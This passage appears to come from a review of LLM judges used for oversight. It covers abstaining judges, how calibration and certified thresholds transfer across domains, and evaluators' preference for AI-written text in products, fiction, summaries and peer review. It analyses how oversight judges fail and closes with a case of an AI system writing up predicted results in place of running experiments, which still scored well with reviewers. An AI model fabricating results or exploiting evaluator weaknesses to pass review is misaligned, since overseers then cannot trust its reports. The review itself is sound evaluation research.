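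Search raised this judge's accuracy on PopQA from 44% to 88% before any abstention, but the search results don't explain all of the gain in coverage. In one control, the judge received the second-pass prompt without any search results. At a 20% target, this raised coverage on HotpotQA from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% for the full system, and on TriviaQA from 59% to 83%. At a 10% target on HotpotQA, coverage was higher with this control than with real search results (9% against 4%). The paper attributes the gain to retrieved evidence and reports coverage of no more than 7% on HotpotQA for the controls without search, which overlooks this control.

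The wording of the two prompts might explain it. Only the first prompt includes a worked example, and the answer in that example is correct. If the example makes the judge too willing to pass answers, removing it could improve both the judge's verdicts and its confidence. An overseer should try a better prompt before spending resources on search.

Another weakness is that the labels came from a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with the dataset's reference answers and labeled it correct or incorrect. The certified error rate therefore measures disagreement with this model, which belongs to the same family as three of the four judges. If this model and a judge both accept an answer that is close but wrong, the experiment counts the judge's verdict as correct.

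Coverage also depends heavily on the labelling method. For the 14B judge on Natural Questions at a 20% target, coverage was 81% with the model's labels, 11% when an answer had to match a reference exactly, and 0% when it had to share enough words with one. Badshah and colleagues reasonably prefer the model's labels because string matching rejects correct answers with different wording. However, an overseer would need people to check a sample of those labels before treating the 20% as an ordinary error rate.

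Better signals of when a judge is correct could let it keep many verdicts it would otherwise withhold. The researchers trained a small adapter on the judge to predict whether its verdicts were correct. At a 10% target, this raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44%. At a 5% target, it raised coverage on PopQA from 0% to 71% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 12% to 0%.

The same search queries, rerun three months later, returned pages that overlapped with the original results by an average of 47% on TriviaQA and 40% on HotpotQA. With the old thresholds, average error rates still met every target, and coverage changed by at most 6 points. Search also made the judge less certain on 14–29% of questions, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted each other.

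### Many candidates and numerical ratings

Developers often ask a judge to choose the best of many answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that in this setting, higher confidence no longer reliably means better agreement with people. The researchers compared 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement than a more lenient one. This would happen in 0% of comparisons if confidence tracked agreement perfectly and in about 50% if the two were unrelated. The rate rose from 14% with five candidates to 34% with 20 for Qwen2.5-72B choosing among summaries, and from 24% to 46% for Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena. The researchers attribute this to dilution, because the judge has to spread its probability over more candidates, several of which may be nearly as good as the best.

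Their method has two steps. It first makes a shortlist that, at least 90% of the time, contains the answer people prefer. It then picks the top answer on the shortlist if it leads the runner-up by a large enough margin, and otherwise abstains. If the second step is also right at least 90% of the time when the shortlist contains the preferred answer, overall agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This also assumes that the shortlist doesn't miss the preferred answer more often when the margin is large, which was true in the six cases the researchers report.

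With ten candidate summaries, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 64% of cases and reached the target of 81% agreement in 95.8% of splits. When it chose directly among all ten, it accepted 50% of cases and reached the target in 72.6% of splits. Li and colleagues conclude that the one-step guarantee fails because confidence no longer tracks agreement. But fixed-sequence testing is valid for any order of thresholds fixed in advance, so a poor order should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee.

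Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. For Llama-3-8B choosing directly among summaries, agreement averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, yet it reportedly reached 81% in 53.8% of splits. That would make the median at least 81%, but a median is always within one standard deviation of the mean, so it can be at most 79.3% here. Separately, the published pseudocode mistakenly accepts every verdict when no threshold passes the test.

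The human labels are also indirect, because the original datasets contain only comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers grouped these by question, treated the answer that people preferred most often as the best, and added model-written answers to questions that had too few. People never compared all 20 candidates, so a judge could lose credit for picking an added answer that people would have liked more. The finding about confidence is plausible and easy to check on other data, but the success rates are hard to rely on.

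A judge that gives ratings can report a range instead of abstaining. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested conformal methods that put an interval around a rating from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o mini rated summaries, the intervals from one standard method averaged 1.15 points wide for consistency and 2.87 for coherence, and they contained the human rating 93–94% of the time. On four reasoning datasets with about 200 items each, the intervals were 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale that spans only 4 points, which is almost the same as abstaining. Some methods gave narrower intervals but fell far short of 90% coverage of the human ratings, with one as low as 69%.

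### Which cases the judges decline

Abstaining does the least harm when neither answer is clearly right. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human preferences per pair for a set of Chatbot Arena response pairs. An average of 90% of people sided with the majority on pairs that their cascade accepted, compared with 82% on pairs where it abstained. With so few people per pair, random choices would still put an average of 69–75% in the majority, so many of the pairs where it abstained were probably close calls. The two groups of pairs didn't differ significantly in how similar the responses were in length or wording.

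But judges also abstain on difficult questions with definite answers, like those in JudgeBench. SCOPE's 14B judge accepted only 11.4% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 89.2% on RewardBench. If an overseer gave the judge equal numbers of pairs from both benchmarks and kept these thresholds, about 89% of the accepted verdicts would come from RewardBench. The overall error rate would then be a very poor measure of the judge's competence on difficult reasoning.

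Answers from stronger models can also be harder to judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the 14B judge accepted 86% of verdicts on Qwen3-8B's HotpotQA answers at a 20% target, but only 53% on Llama-3.1-70B's. On Natural Questions, coverage fell from 81% to 51%. Overseers usually need a reliable judge most for the strongest models, but this judge left about half of Llama-3.1-70B's answers to people.

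None of the three systems gives more weight to errors that would do more damage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* treats passing a false answer and failing a true one as equally bad. If 95% of the answers are correct, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 5% but misses every false answer. An overseer who mainly wants to catch false answers should certify the error rate among passed answers separately and measure what share of all false answers the judge catches.

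## Audits of calibrated judges moved to a new domain

The abstaining judges in the previous section were calibrated and tested on items from the same dataset. An overseer may have labels for mathematics answers but need verdicts on summaries. Researchers have begun to measure, mostly with small models, how well a confidence correction or threshold fitted on one task works on another.

### Thirteen judges and eight domains

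Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ran the broadest of these audits. They took 40 questions from each of eight datasets, covering school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two kinds of yes/no question, Python programming, common misconceptions and chat summaries. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered them. The judges were twelve open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge saw the question and a reference answer, and scored Qwen's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness.

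The labels came from fixed rules, such as matching the final number or running a program's unit tests. The labels for summaries and misconceptions are weaker because they depend on word overlap with the reference, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, apparently the model that wrote the answers, labeled the borderline cases. Those cases made up 65% of the summaries.

For each ordered pair of datasets, the researchers fitted a correction on 24 answers from the source and tested it on 24 from the target. The eight smallest judges gave 448 such transfers. Repeating those with answers from a second model and adding the five larger judges brings the total to 1,176, but all reuse the same 320 questions.

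The two main corrections change the judge's number s as follows, where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)):

- **Temperature scaling:** σ(logit(s) / T)
- **Platt scaling:** σ(a · logit(s) + b)

A temperature T above 1 pulls every number towards 50% but never past it. Platt scaling also moves all the numbers up or down, so that their average matches the share of correct answers in the source. The table gives results for the eight smallest judges. The error is the mean squared difference between the corrected number and the label, and a transfer counts as harmed if the correction increased the error.

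| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Error | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | source | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature | source | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | all seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 from the target | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 from the target | 0.243 | 9% |

Always answering 50% would have given an error of 0.25. The uncorrected judges did much worse, and only temperature scaling with target labels did slightly better. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing extreme confidence. The scores contained little information to begin with, since a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one only 61% of the time.

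The paper's headline comparison, between temperature scaling with target labels (9% harmed) and Platt scaling with source labels (34%), changes both the method and the labels. For temperature scaling alone, target labels reduced the harm rate only from 13% to 9%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Target labels mattered much more for Platt scaling. In a fifth of the fits to source labels, Platt scaling had learned almost nothing except how common correct answers were. If 90% of answers are correct in the source and 20% in the target, predicting 90% for every answer gives a mean squared error of 0.65.

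Platt scaling with source labels was riskier for better judges. It harmed 55% of transfers among the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average error from 0.232 to 0.284, while using 16 target labels lowered the error to 0.180 and harmed no transfer.

Neither correction changes the order of the judge's scores as long as a is positive, so an overseer who refits the acceptance threshold afterwards will accept the same answers as before. The corrections do damage when the threshold stays fixed. In one test that accepted answers scoring at least 50%, Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut the share accepted from 74% to 37%.

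### Why an accuracy gap can warn but not reassure

An overseer might look for trouble by comparing the share of correct answers in the two domains. Afrin and Shihab call the difference the accuracy gap, although it measures the accuracy of the model being judged, not of the judge. Let π be the share of correct answers and μ the average corrected confidence. The calibration error in the target is at least |π_target − μ_target|, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in an average but can't make it worse. If confidence was right on average in the source, it follows that

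calibration error in the target ≥ |π_target − π_source| − |μ_target − μ_source|.

Suppose a judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% in a new domain, while its average confidence falls from 80% to 75%. Its calibration error there is then at least 75 − 50 = 25 percentage points.

A judge can be miscalibrated in the target domain even when the gap is zero. Suppose a judge assigns a 25% chance of being correct to half of the answers and 75% to the other half, and both numbers are accurate in the source domain. In the target domain, answers scored 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those scored 75% are correct 25% of the time. Half of the answers are correct in each domain, so the gap is zero, but every score is off by 50 percentage points.

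In the experiments, the gap barely predicted whether Platt scaling would help or harm. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 with answers from the second model. The judge's error on 16 labelled target answers was a better predictor with both sets of answers.

Afrin and Shihab also turned the inequality into a certificate that a correction has failed. It can reject a correction but never approve one. To allow for sampling error, it subtracts six margins from the observed gap, four for the source and two for the target. Each margin is

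ε = √(ln(4(K + 1) / δ) / 2n),

where K is the number of corrections under test, n the number of labels in the domain, and 1 − δ the confidence level. With six corrections, 95% confidence and 16 labels, ε is 44 points. The certificate then subtracts more than 260 points from a gap that can't exceed 100, so it rejected nothing in 2,688 tests. Reducing ε to 5 points takes 1,266 labels in each domain. Even then, the gap would have to exceed the change in average confidence by more than 40 points to certify a calibration error above 10. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, the certificate detected 13% of the transfers with an error that large.

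Much of this difficulty comes from using source data. The lower bound in the first inequality, |π_target − μ_target|, needs only target data and is never weaker. Suppose a judge's average confidence on a large number of unlabelled target answers is 90%, and 5 of 16 labelled ones are correct. By the Clopper–Pearson bound, the true share of correct answers is at most about 55%, so the calibration error is at least 35 points. Sixteen labels can therefore reveal a grossly overconfident judge, but they would not detect the judge that swaps 25% and 75%.

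### Changing proportions of known groups

Reweighting the source data made no difference in the audit. A simple classifier could tell source questions from target questions almost perfectly, so the domains lacked the overlap that reweighting needs, and the weights came out nearly equal. The same code worked in an artificial test where the domains overlapped.

CS-WCP, the same two researchers' method from the section on theory, deals with a milder change, in the proportions of known groups. It has three steps:

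1. Count each group in unlabelled samples of old and new traffic, and put a confidence interval around each share.
2. Turn the intervals into a range of possible weights. If coding was 10–20% of the old traffic and is 30–45% of the new, its weight lies between 1.5 and 4.5.
3. Keep each possible answer, "correct" or "incorrect", if any combination of weights within these ranges would keep it. If both remain, the judge is undecided.

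Shihab and Afrin compared it with ordinary conformal prediction, with a coverage target of 90%. In one set of 336 transfers, they changed only the proportions of known groups. In another set, they moved the judge to a different task, and an algorithm sorted the inputs into three groups by their wording. The shares in the last two rows are estimated from the average set sizes.

| Change | Method | Sets containing the right answer | Transfers below 90% | Single verdicts |
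|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | ordinary | 95.4% | 44 | 34% |
| Group proportions | CS-WCP | 97.3% | 13 | 26% |
| New task | ordinary | 88.2% | 128 | about 39% |
| New task | CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 | about 13% |

CS-WCP left about three quarters of verdicts undecided when only the proportions changed and about seven eighths on new tasks. Its high success rates overstate how reliable its single verdicts are, because a set with both answers always contains the right one, so all the misses fall among the single verdicts. On new tasks, about 13 of every 100 inputs received a single verdict and 3.8 of those were misses, so an overseer who accepted the single verdicts would have had a selective error rate of about 29%. The rate would have been about 11% when only the proportions changed.

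Ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target of 98%, a cruder safeguard, did at least as well as CS-WCP on new tasks. Its sets were almost the same size on average, and it left 31 transfers below 90%, compared with 48 for CS-WCP. However, an overseer would not have known in advance to choose 98%, whereas CS-WCP uses the group counts to set how conservative its sets are.

### Rating intervals and certified thresholds

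Calibration can fail even when the new task is closely related to the old one. For each of three judges, Sheng and colleagues fitted intervals around its 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries and used them on dialogue summaries, then did the reverse. Both datasets cover the same four qualities. The intervals contained the human rating at least 90% of the time in only one of the 24 combinations of judge, quality and direction.

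The worst result was for GPT-4o mini's ratings of factual consistency in dialogue summaries, where the intervals contained the human rating 18% of the time. These intervals averaged 0.54 points wide, which would have made the judge look most certain on these ratings. When calibrated on the dialogues themselves, one standard method needed intervals 1.84 points wide to reach 90% coverage. Moving the ends of each interval to the nearest possible rating brought six of the 24 combinations up to 90% coverage.

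In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds certified with the Clopper–Pearson bound. They used small language models that return a probability for each option on a list. These options can be pass and fail verdicts on an answer. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on four familiar tasks and tested them on nine changed datasets, with three training runs each. The changes included new subjects, different label frequencies, requests that fit none of the options, and reworded options. The table shows how many of the 27 tests exceeded a target error rate of 10%, and the average coverage.

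| Rule for answering | 0.6B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15 / 43% | 5 / 56% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 / 38% | 3 / 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 / 33% | 6 / 60% |
| Conformal set with one option | 14 / 54% | 9 / 74% |

The first two rules use the same certification procedure and data, so the difference comes from the score. The learned score also accounts for the number of options, which matters because a probability of 60% means something different with two options than with 77. The full system adds a check that applies a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs, but it had little effect.

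Unfamiliar inputs were often safer than those resembling the familiar tasks. The learned score allowed no answers on bank customers' requests, which had 77 possible intents. On MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions resembled the familiar tasks, the small model answered 18% of questions and got 27% of those wrong. At a stricter target of 5%, the full system usually found no threshold it could certify. It had no violations on the changed inputs, but only because it answered almost none of them.

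New labels helped in some domains. After fine-tuning on another set of customer requests and certifying a threshold on 160 labelled examples, the small model answered 44.5% of the requests with a 4.5% error rate, whereas it had answered none with the old threshold. After the same procedure on financial tweets, it answered only about five of 400 and got two wrong.

Saeed and colleagues also tested alarms for changes in a stream of inputs. When only label frequencies changed, alarms based on confidence or on distance from familiar data went off in at most 1% of streams. A test that compared verdict frequencies in the model's last 50 outputs with their usual levels detected 95–99% of these changes, after about 36 inputs. Its false-alarm rate was 6–10%.

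### Correcting an average when label frequencies change

If only the label frequencies have changed, the formula from Lee and colleagues can still recover the true share of correct answers. For example, the judge from the section on theory passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones. If the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 20%, the judge passes 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of answers, and the formula gives (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 20%.

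| | Half of answers correct | A fifth correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passes | 60% | 42% |
| Corrected share of correct answers | 50% | 20% |
| Passed answers that are correct | 75% | 43% |
| Failed answers that are incorrect | 88% | 97% |

The corrected average is right in both columns, but a "pass" that used to be right three times in four is now right only 43% of the time. An overseer can calculate this new rate with Bayes' rule and stop trusting passes, but still can't tell which passed answers are correct.

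Other corrections get even the average wrong here. Prediction-powered inference adds the average difference between labels and verdicts in the calibration data, which is −10 points, and gives 32%. Assuming that 75% of passed answers and 12.5% of failed ones are still correct gives 39%.

Lee and colleagues' test under changed frequencies was a simulation that held the judge's error rates fixed, so it doesn't show that the rates stay fixed in practice. They acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could change the rates, and suggest using separate rates for groups such as short and long answers. Afrin and Shihab's audit gives some reason to doubt that the rates stay fixed. In it, a label-shift correction that assumes the judge's scores depend on correctness in the same way in both domains harmed 49% of transfers, although it had only 16 unlabelled scores per transfer.

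### Which assumptions an overseer can check

| Repair | What has to stay the same | What unlabelled data can show | What target labels can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence correction from another domain | how often answers with a given score are correct | whether average confidence has changed | whether average confidence matches the share of correct answers |
| CS-WCP | the inputs within each group, and the judge's competence on them | the groups' proportions, and any group missing from the old data | some differences in the share of correct answers within a group |
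| Certified threshold | the error rate among accepted verdicts | whether inputs or verdict frequencies have changed | an upper bound on the new error rate |
| Corrected average | the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers | whether the pass rate has changed, but not why | both error rates |

The last row is the easiest to misread. If the judge above starts passing 66% of answers, the share of correct answers may have risen from 50% to 60%, or it may still be 50% and the judge may now be failing only 58% of incorrect answers instead of 70%. The formula gives 60% correct in both cases.

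The labelled check for CS-WCP used 120 answers from each domain and found evidence against CS-WCP's assumptions in 71 of the 336 moves to a new task. An overseer with 120 labels from the target domain could instead directly bound the error rate among accepted verdicts, provided the judge accepts enough of them.

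## Comparative studies of how evaluators score human-made and AI-generated content

The audits in the previous section moved judges to new tasks and subjects, but the author can change too, as when a judge calibrated on essays by people starts to receive essays by AI models. This matters to an overseer if evaluators make different mistakes on human and AI content. Most studies pair a human text with an AI text on the same subject and count how often a judge chooses the AI text. A high count doesn't prove the judge wrong, because the AI text may be better, so how to interpret the count depends on what each study treats as the right answer.

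### How a taste for AI text changes competence

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula but adds a fixed bonus b to any AI text:

P(judge picks the AI text) = σ(q_AI − q_human + b),

where q is the true quality of each text. The table shows the judge's accuracy with no bonus and with a bonus of one point.

| Better text | Accuracy, b = 0 | Accuracy, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI text, by one point | 73% | 88% |
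| Human text, by one point | 73% | 50% |

If the human text and the AI text are each better in half the pairs, the bonus for AI text lowers average accuracy only from 73% to 69%, even though the judge is now right only half the time when the human text is better. If the AI text is better in nine pairs out of ten, the bonus raises average accuracy to 84%. The biased judge would therefore score higher than an unbiased one on a benchmark where the AI text is usually better. A benchmark that contains only AI text would not reveal the bias, because the bonus cancels out when both texts receive it.

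### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between items that differed only in who had described them. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each described once by a person and once by each of the five models. The models saw every pair in both orders and had to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. Research assistants were given the same choices, but only for the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and didn't know who had written them. The table shows how often each group chose the AI text.

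| Items | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The largest gap, for GPT-4's product descriptions, is 53 percentage points, so a model's choice must have differed from a person's on at least 53% of those pairs, on average. The smallest gap, for GPT-3.5's film summaries, doesn't show that models and people agreed, because two evaluators can each choose the AI text about 57% of the time but for different films. The comparison only measures an overall preference for AI or human text, so it misses every other kind of error.

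The product descriptions are also the best-matched texts, because GPT-4 first listed the facts in each human description and the models wrote their versions from that list. For papers, the models received the full text without its abstract, plus an instruction to match the length of the human abstract. For films, they received only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in plot details as well as style.

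Some judges strongly favored whichever text came first. GPT-4 chose the first text in 73% of its film comparisons. This bias probably hides part of the preference for AI text, because a judge that always picks the first text will choose the AI version exactly half the time when each pair is shown in both orders.

In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the judges may have responded to superficial regularities of style rather than to AI authorship itself. Yu also suggested that some human texts, especially amateur ones, may have been less polished, and that preferring effective writing isn't prejudice.

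The original researchers answered in *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. They define the bias as the extent to which models prefer AI text more than people do, which already subtracts any quality that people can also see. They accept that style may be the cause, but argue that a judge is still wrong to treat a description's style as evidence about the product.

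The reply is convincing on the second point. An overseer needs to know whether a judge's verdicts are wrong, not whether the judge has in some sense recognized an AI author. The cause still matters for predicting which verdicts are wrong, since a judge that responds to style will also overrate a human text that an AI model has polished. On quality, the strength of the reply depends on the human baseline, which comes from 13 research assistants, six for each dataset. An odd choice of six people could explain the gaps of 11 and 17 points on scientific abstracts, but is unlikely to explain the gap of 53 points. Research assistants also may not be the best judges of which paper belongs in a literature review.

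### A shared taste and self-preference

The same data can show whether each model prefers its own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results as three tables, one per dataset, with a row for each model as writer and a column for each as judge. The share of pairs in which judge j chose writer i's text over the human one is then

share = overall average + effect of writer i + effect of judge j + γ (only if i = j) + noise.

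Because every model appears once as its own judge, the own-model premium γ equals the average of the five cells where a model judges itself minus the average of the other twenty. For products, these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Over all three datasets it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

Żatuchin tested whether the 1.9-point premium could be due to chance by reassigning the "own judge" label among the five judges in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these gave a premium at least as large, so p = 0.14. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, but it can't rule out a premium of two or three points. For comparison, the judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

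The right unit of analysis is the pairing of writer and judge, and each dataset has only 25 pairings. Across the 21,828 individual choices, pairings vary by more than chance would produce, for reasons that have nothing to do with a model judging itself. A regression on the individual choices that allows for choices about the same item being related, but not for this variation between pairings, overstates the evidence for self-preference. It gives a pooled premium almost four standard errors above zero.

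The reanalysis covers five models released by 2024, only two of which come from the same company. Its underlying counts are public. Żatuchin runs a business that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to that business.

A preference shared by all the judges is harder for an overseer to correct than self-preference. A panel can counter self-preference by excluding any judge from the same model family as the writer, but adding judges from other companies doesn't help if they share the preference too.

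Studies of self-preference, several of which Żatuchin reviews, have found mixed results. In one test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Another study found that only about half of previously reported cases survived a stricter statistical check. The evidence that judges favour models from their own family looks somewhat stronger, with lifts of 3 to 12 points in two 2026 studies. Perplexity may be a common cause. Wataoka and co-authors found in 2024 that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is predictable to it, and models trained on similar data probably find each other's text predictable too. Clymer and colleagues' reward models showed a similar pattern.

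An evaluator can also be right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding, where a program or reference answer settles which response is right. They found that much of the self-preference of strong models was justified, because their own answers were right more often. Self-preference was harmful when a judge's own answer was wrong, and strong judges were then especially likely to prefer it anyway.

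A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge answers 90% of questions correctly, a weaker model answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. Only the judge is right on 36% of questions (0.9 × 0.4), and only the weaker model is right on 6% (0.1 × 0.6). If the judge always picks its own answer, it will choose correctly in 36 of every 42 pairs with exactly one correct answer (86%) and wrongly in all 6 where the weaker model is right.

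### Literary prose

No program can check which of two paragraphs is better written, so studies of literary prose rely on experts or on assumptions about which author writes better. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five datasets into a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. One dataset pairs paragraphs by award-winning authors with imitations that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a content summary and style instructions. In another, professional writers ranked AI drafts and edited versions of them. A third pairs paragraphs by award-winning authors with imitations by creative-writing students. The table shows accuracy on these three datasets and the average over all five.

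| Evaluator | Author v. AI imitation | AI drafts and edits | Author v. student | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 39.2% | 47.3% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3% | 54.2% | 34.0% | 60.5% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100.0% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 65.0% |
| Specialist reward model | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 74.3% |

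GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the award-winning author's text in 92.5% of comparisons, while the general reward model chose the author's text in 90.3%. The reward model did worst when both texts were human, usually choosing the student's, so a bias toward AI text doesn't explain its modest overall score of 60.5%.

No reader compared the authors' paragraphs with the imitations. The benchmark treats the award-winning author's paragraph as the better one, which is plausible on average but may be false for some pairs. Pangram, which detects AI text and doesn't assess quality, gets every pair right, so high accuracy on this benchmark could reflect either good literary judgment or a bias against AI text.

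The same doubt applies to the specialist, a small network that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on 1,000 AI passages and expert-edited versions of them. It may have learned what makes writing good, or which habits are typical of AI drafts. Without the comparisons between authors and AI imitations, its average falls from 74.3% to 67.9%, and its lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about four. It still leads on the drafts and edits, where the labels come from three professional writers who read and ranked the texts. GPT-4o agreed with those rankings only 37.8% of the time, so an overseer would have done better to reverse its verdicts. The 37.8% is stronger evidence of a real error than the 7.5%, because it is measured against expert rankings.

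People may see little difference between AI stories and those by ordinary, rather than famous, writers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories that people had posted to a Reddit writing forum with 100 that five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote from other prompts on the same forum. A panel of 115 people and one AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who or what wrote them. The table gives average ratings for four of these qualities.

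| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge rated AI stories significantly higher than human ones on all eleven qualities, while people did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. But counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement. On overall creativity, the judge favored AI stories by 0.10 points and people favored them by 0.11. Only the judge's preference was significant, because it gave almost every story the top mark and its ratings hardly varied. They disagreed more on novelty, where the judge favored AI stories by 0.70 points and people by 0.15. The judge's gap was larger than people's on nine of the eleven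 qualities, even though the maximum score of 5 limited how high it could rate the AI stories.

That ceiling is a serious fault in itself, because the judge gave every AI story exactly 5 for creativity, originality and value and so couldn't rank the stories on these qualities. Its ratings of the human stories also agreed poorly with people's, with rank correlations of 0.01 for surprise and 0.23 for creativity.

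Tutone and colleagues call the result self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so a shared taste seems a better explanation. The evidence from human raters has weaknesses too. Each story received only about two ratings. Most raters were native Italian speakers and could choose to read the stories in Italian. Those who did were comparing AI stories with human stories translated by an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the translation may have hidden differences that were visible in English.

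### Reward scores as a detector of AI text

Reward models can favour AI text because developers train language models to produce responses that reward models score highly. In *ReMoDetect* (2024), Lee, Tack and Shin found that text by models trained in this way tended to receive higher reward scores than human text, consistently enough for them to use the score to detect AI writing. They improved the detector by training the reward model to prefer AI text even more strongly, and by adding an intermediate class of human passages that an AI model had partly rewritten.

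If such a detector succeeds, the score correlates with authorship, so a threshold an overseer fitted on human text could accept far more AI text than human text of the same quality. The scores may still be correct, because a perfect reward model would also score the AI text higher if people preferred it.

Skywork's preference for award-winning authors shows that the direction of the preference isn't fixed. The reward models, prompts and human writers all differed between the two studies, and no experiment has separated their effects. An overseer therefore has to measure the direction for each evaluator and type of content instead of applying one standard correction.

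### Summaries and translations

Human and AI summaries can be matched more closely because both start from the same article. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*Blind to the Human Touch*, 2026) took 562 news and how-to articles with human summaries of 95 to 105 words, and had models summarize the same articles in about 100 words. Nine small judge models, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compared the summaries in both orders. A choice counted only if the judge made it both times.

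The judges rarely chose the human summary. They chose the AI summary most often when it shared few words and phrases with the human one, and increasingly picked by position as the overlap grew. The pattern held for every model family tested and for all but the smallest judge. It held even when the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had written the AI summaries, so it didn't require a writer more capable than the judge.

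To get summaries that overlapped heavily with the human ones, the researchers had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping as many long phrases as possible. The content of these versions was still mostly human, and the judges showed much less preference for them. The preference therefore required a large difference in wording, not just light traces of AI style. Summaries that differ that much in wording usually also differ in what they include.

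So the AI summaries could have been better, and the study has no human ratings to rule this out. There is good reason to suspect that they were better for news. Half of the articles come from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset whose reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that news sites published with each article. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that such summaries were of low quality. When they hired freelance writers to produce better ones, people rated the human and AI summaries about equally. A judge may therefore well be right to prefer an AI summary to the highlights.

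*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared published human translations with the output of nine machine translation systems. When annotators chose the best and worst versions of a paragraph, they preferred the human translation in 80–100% of cases, while automatic metrics did so in at most 20%. The systems have improved a great deal since then, but the comparison shows that automated evaluators can rank machine output above human work that readers clearly prefer.

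### Peer review and the effect of polishing

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated peer review of 100 human papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and 100 papers by an AI system given the same keywords. The reviewer, DeepSeek-R1, played three referees, the author replying to them and the chair summarizing their views. On another set of 100 human papers, this reviewer had predicted the conference's real decision 73.7% of the time.

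The AI papers averaged 6.21 out of 10 and the human papers 5.94. With an acceptance threshold of 6, that small difference meant that 78% of the AI papers were accepted, compared with 49% of the human papers. In direct comparisons on the same keywords, the AI paper scored higher in 66% of cases and the human paper in 26%. DeepSeek models had both written the AI papers and reviewed the two sets, but reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern.

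It is hard to argue that these AI papers were better science, because the AI system saved time by writing up predicted results instead of running the experiments. The reviewer had only the manuscript and couldn't have detected this, but the case shows that a high score can be a poor measure of the quality an overseer cares about.

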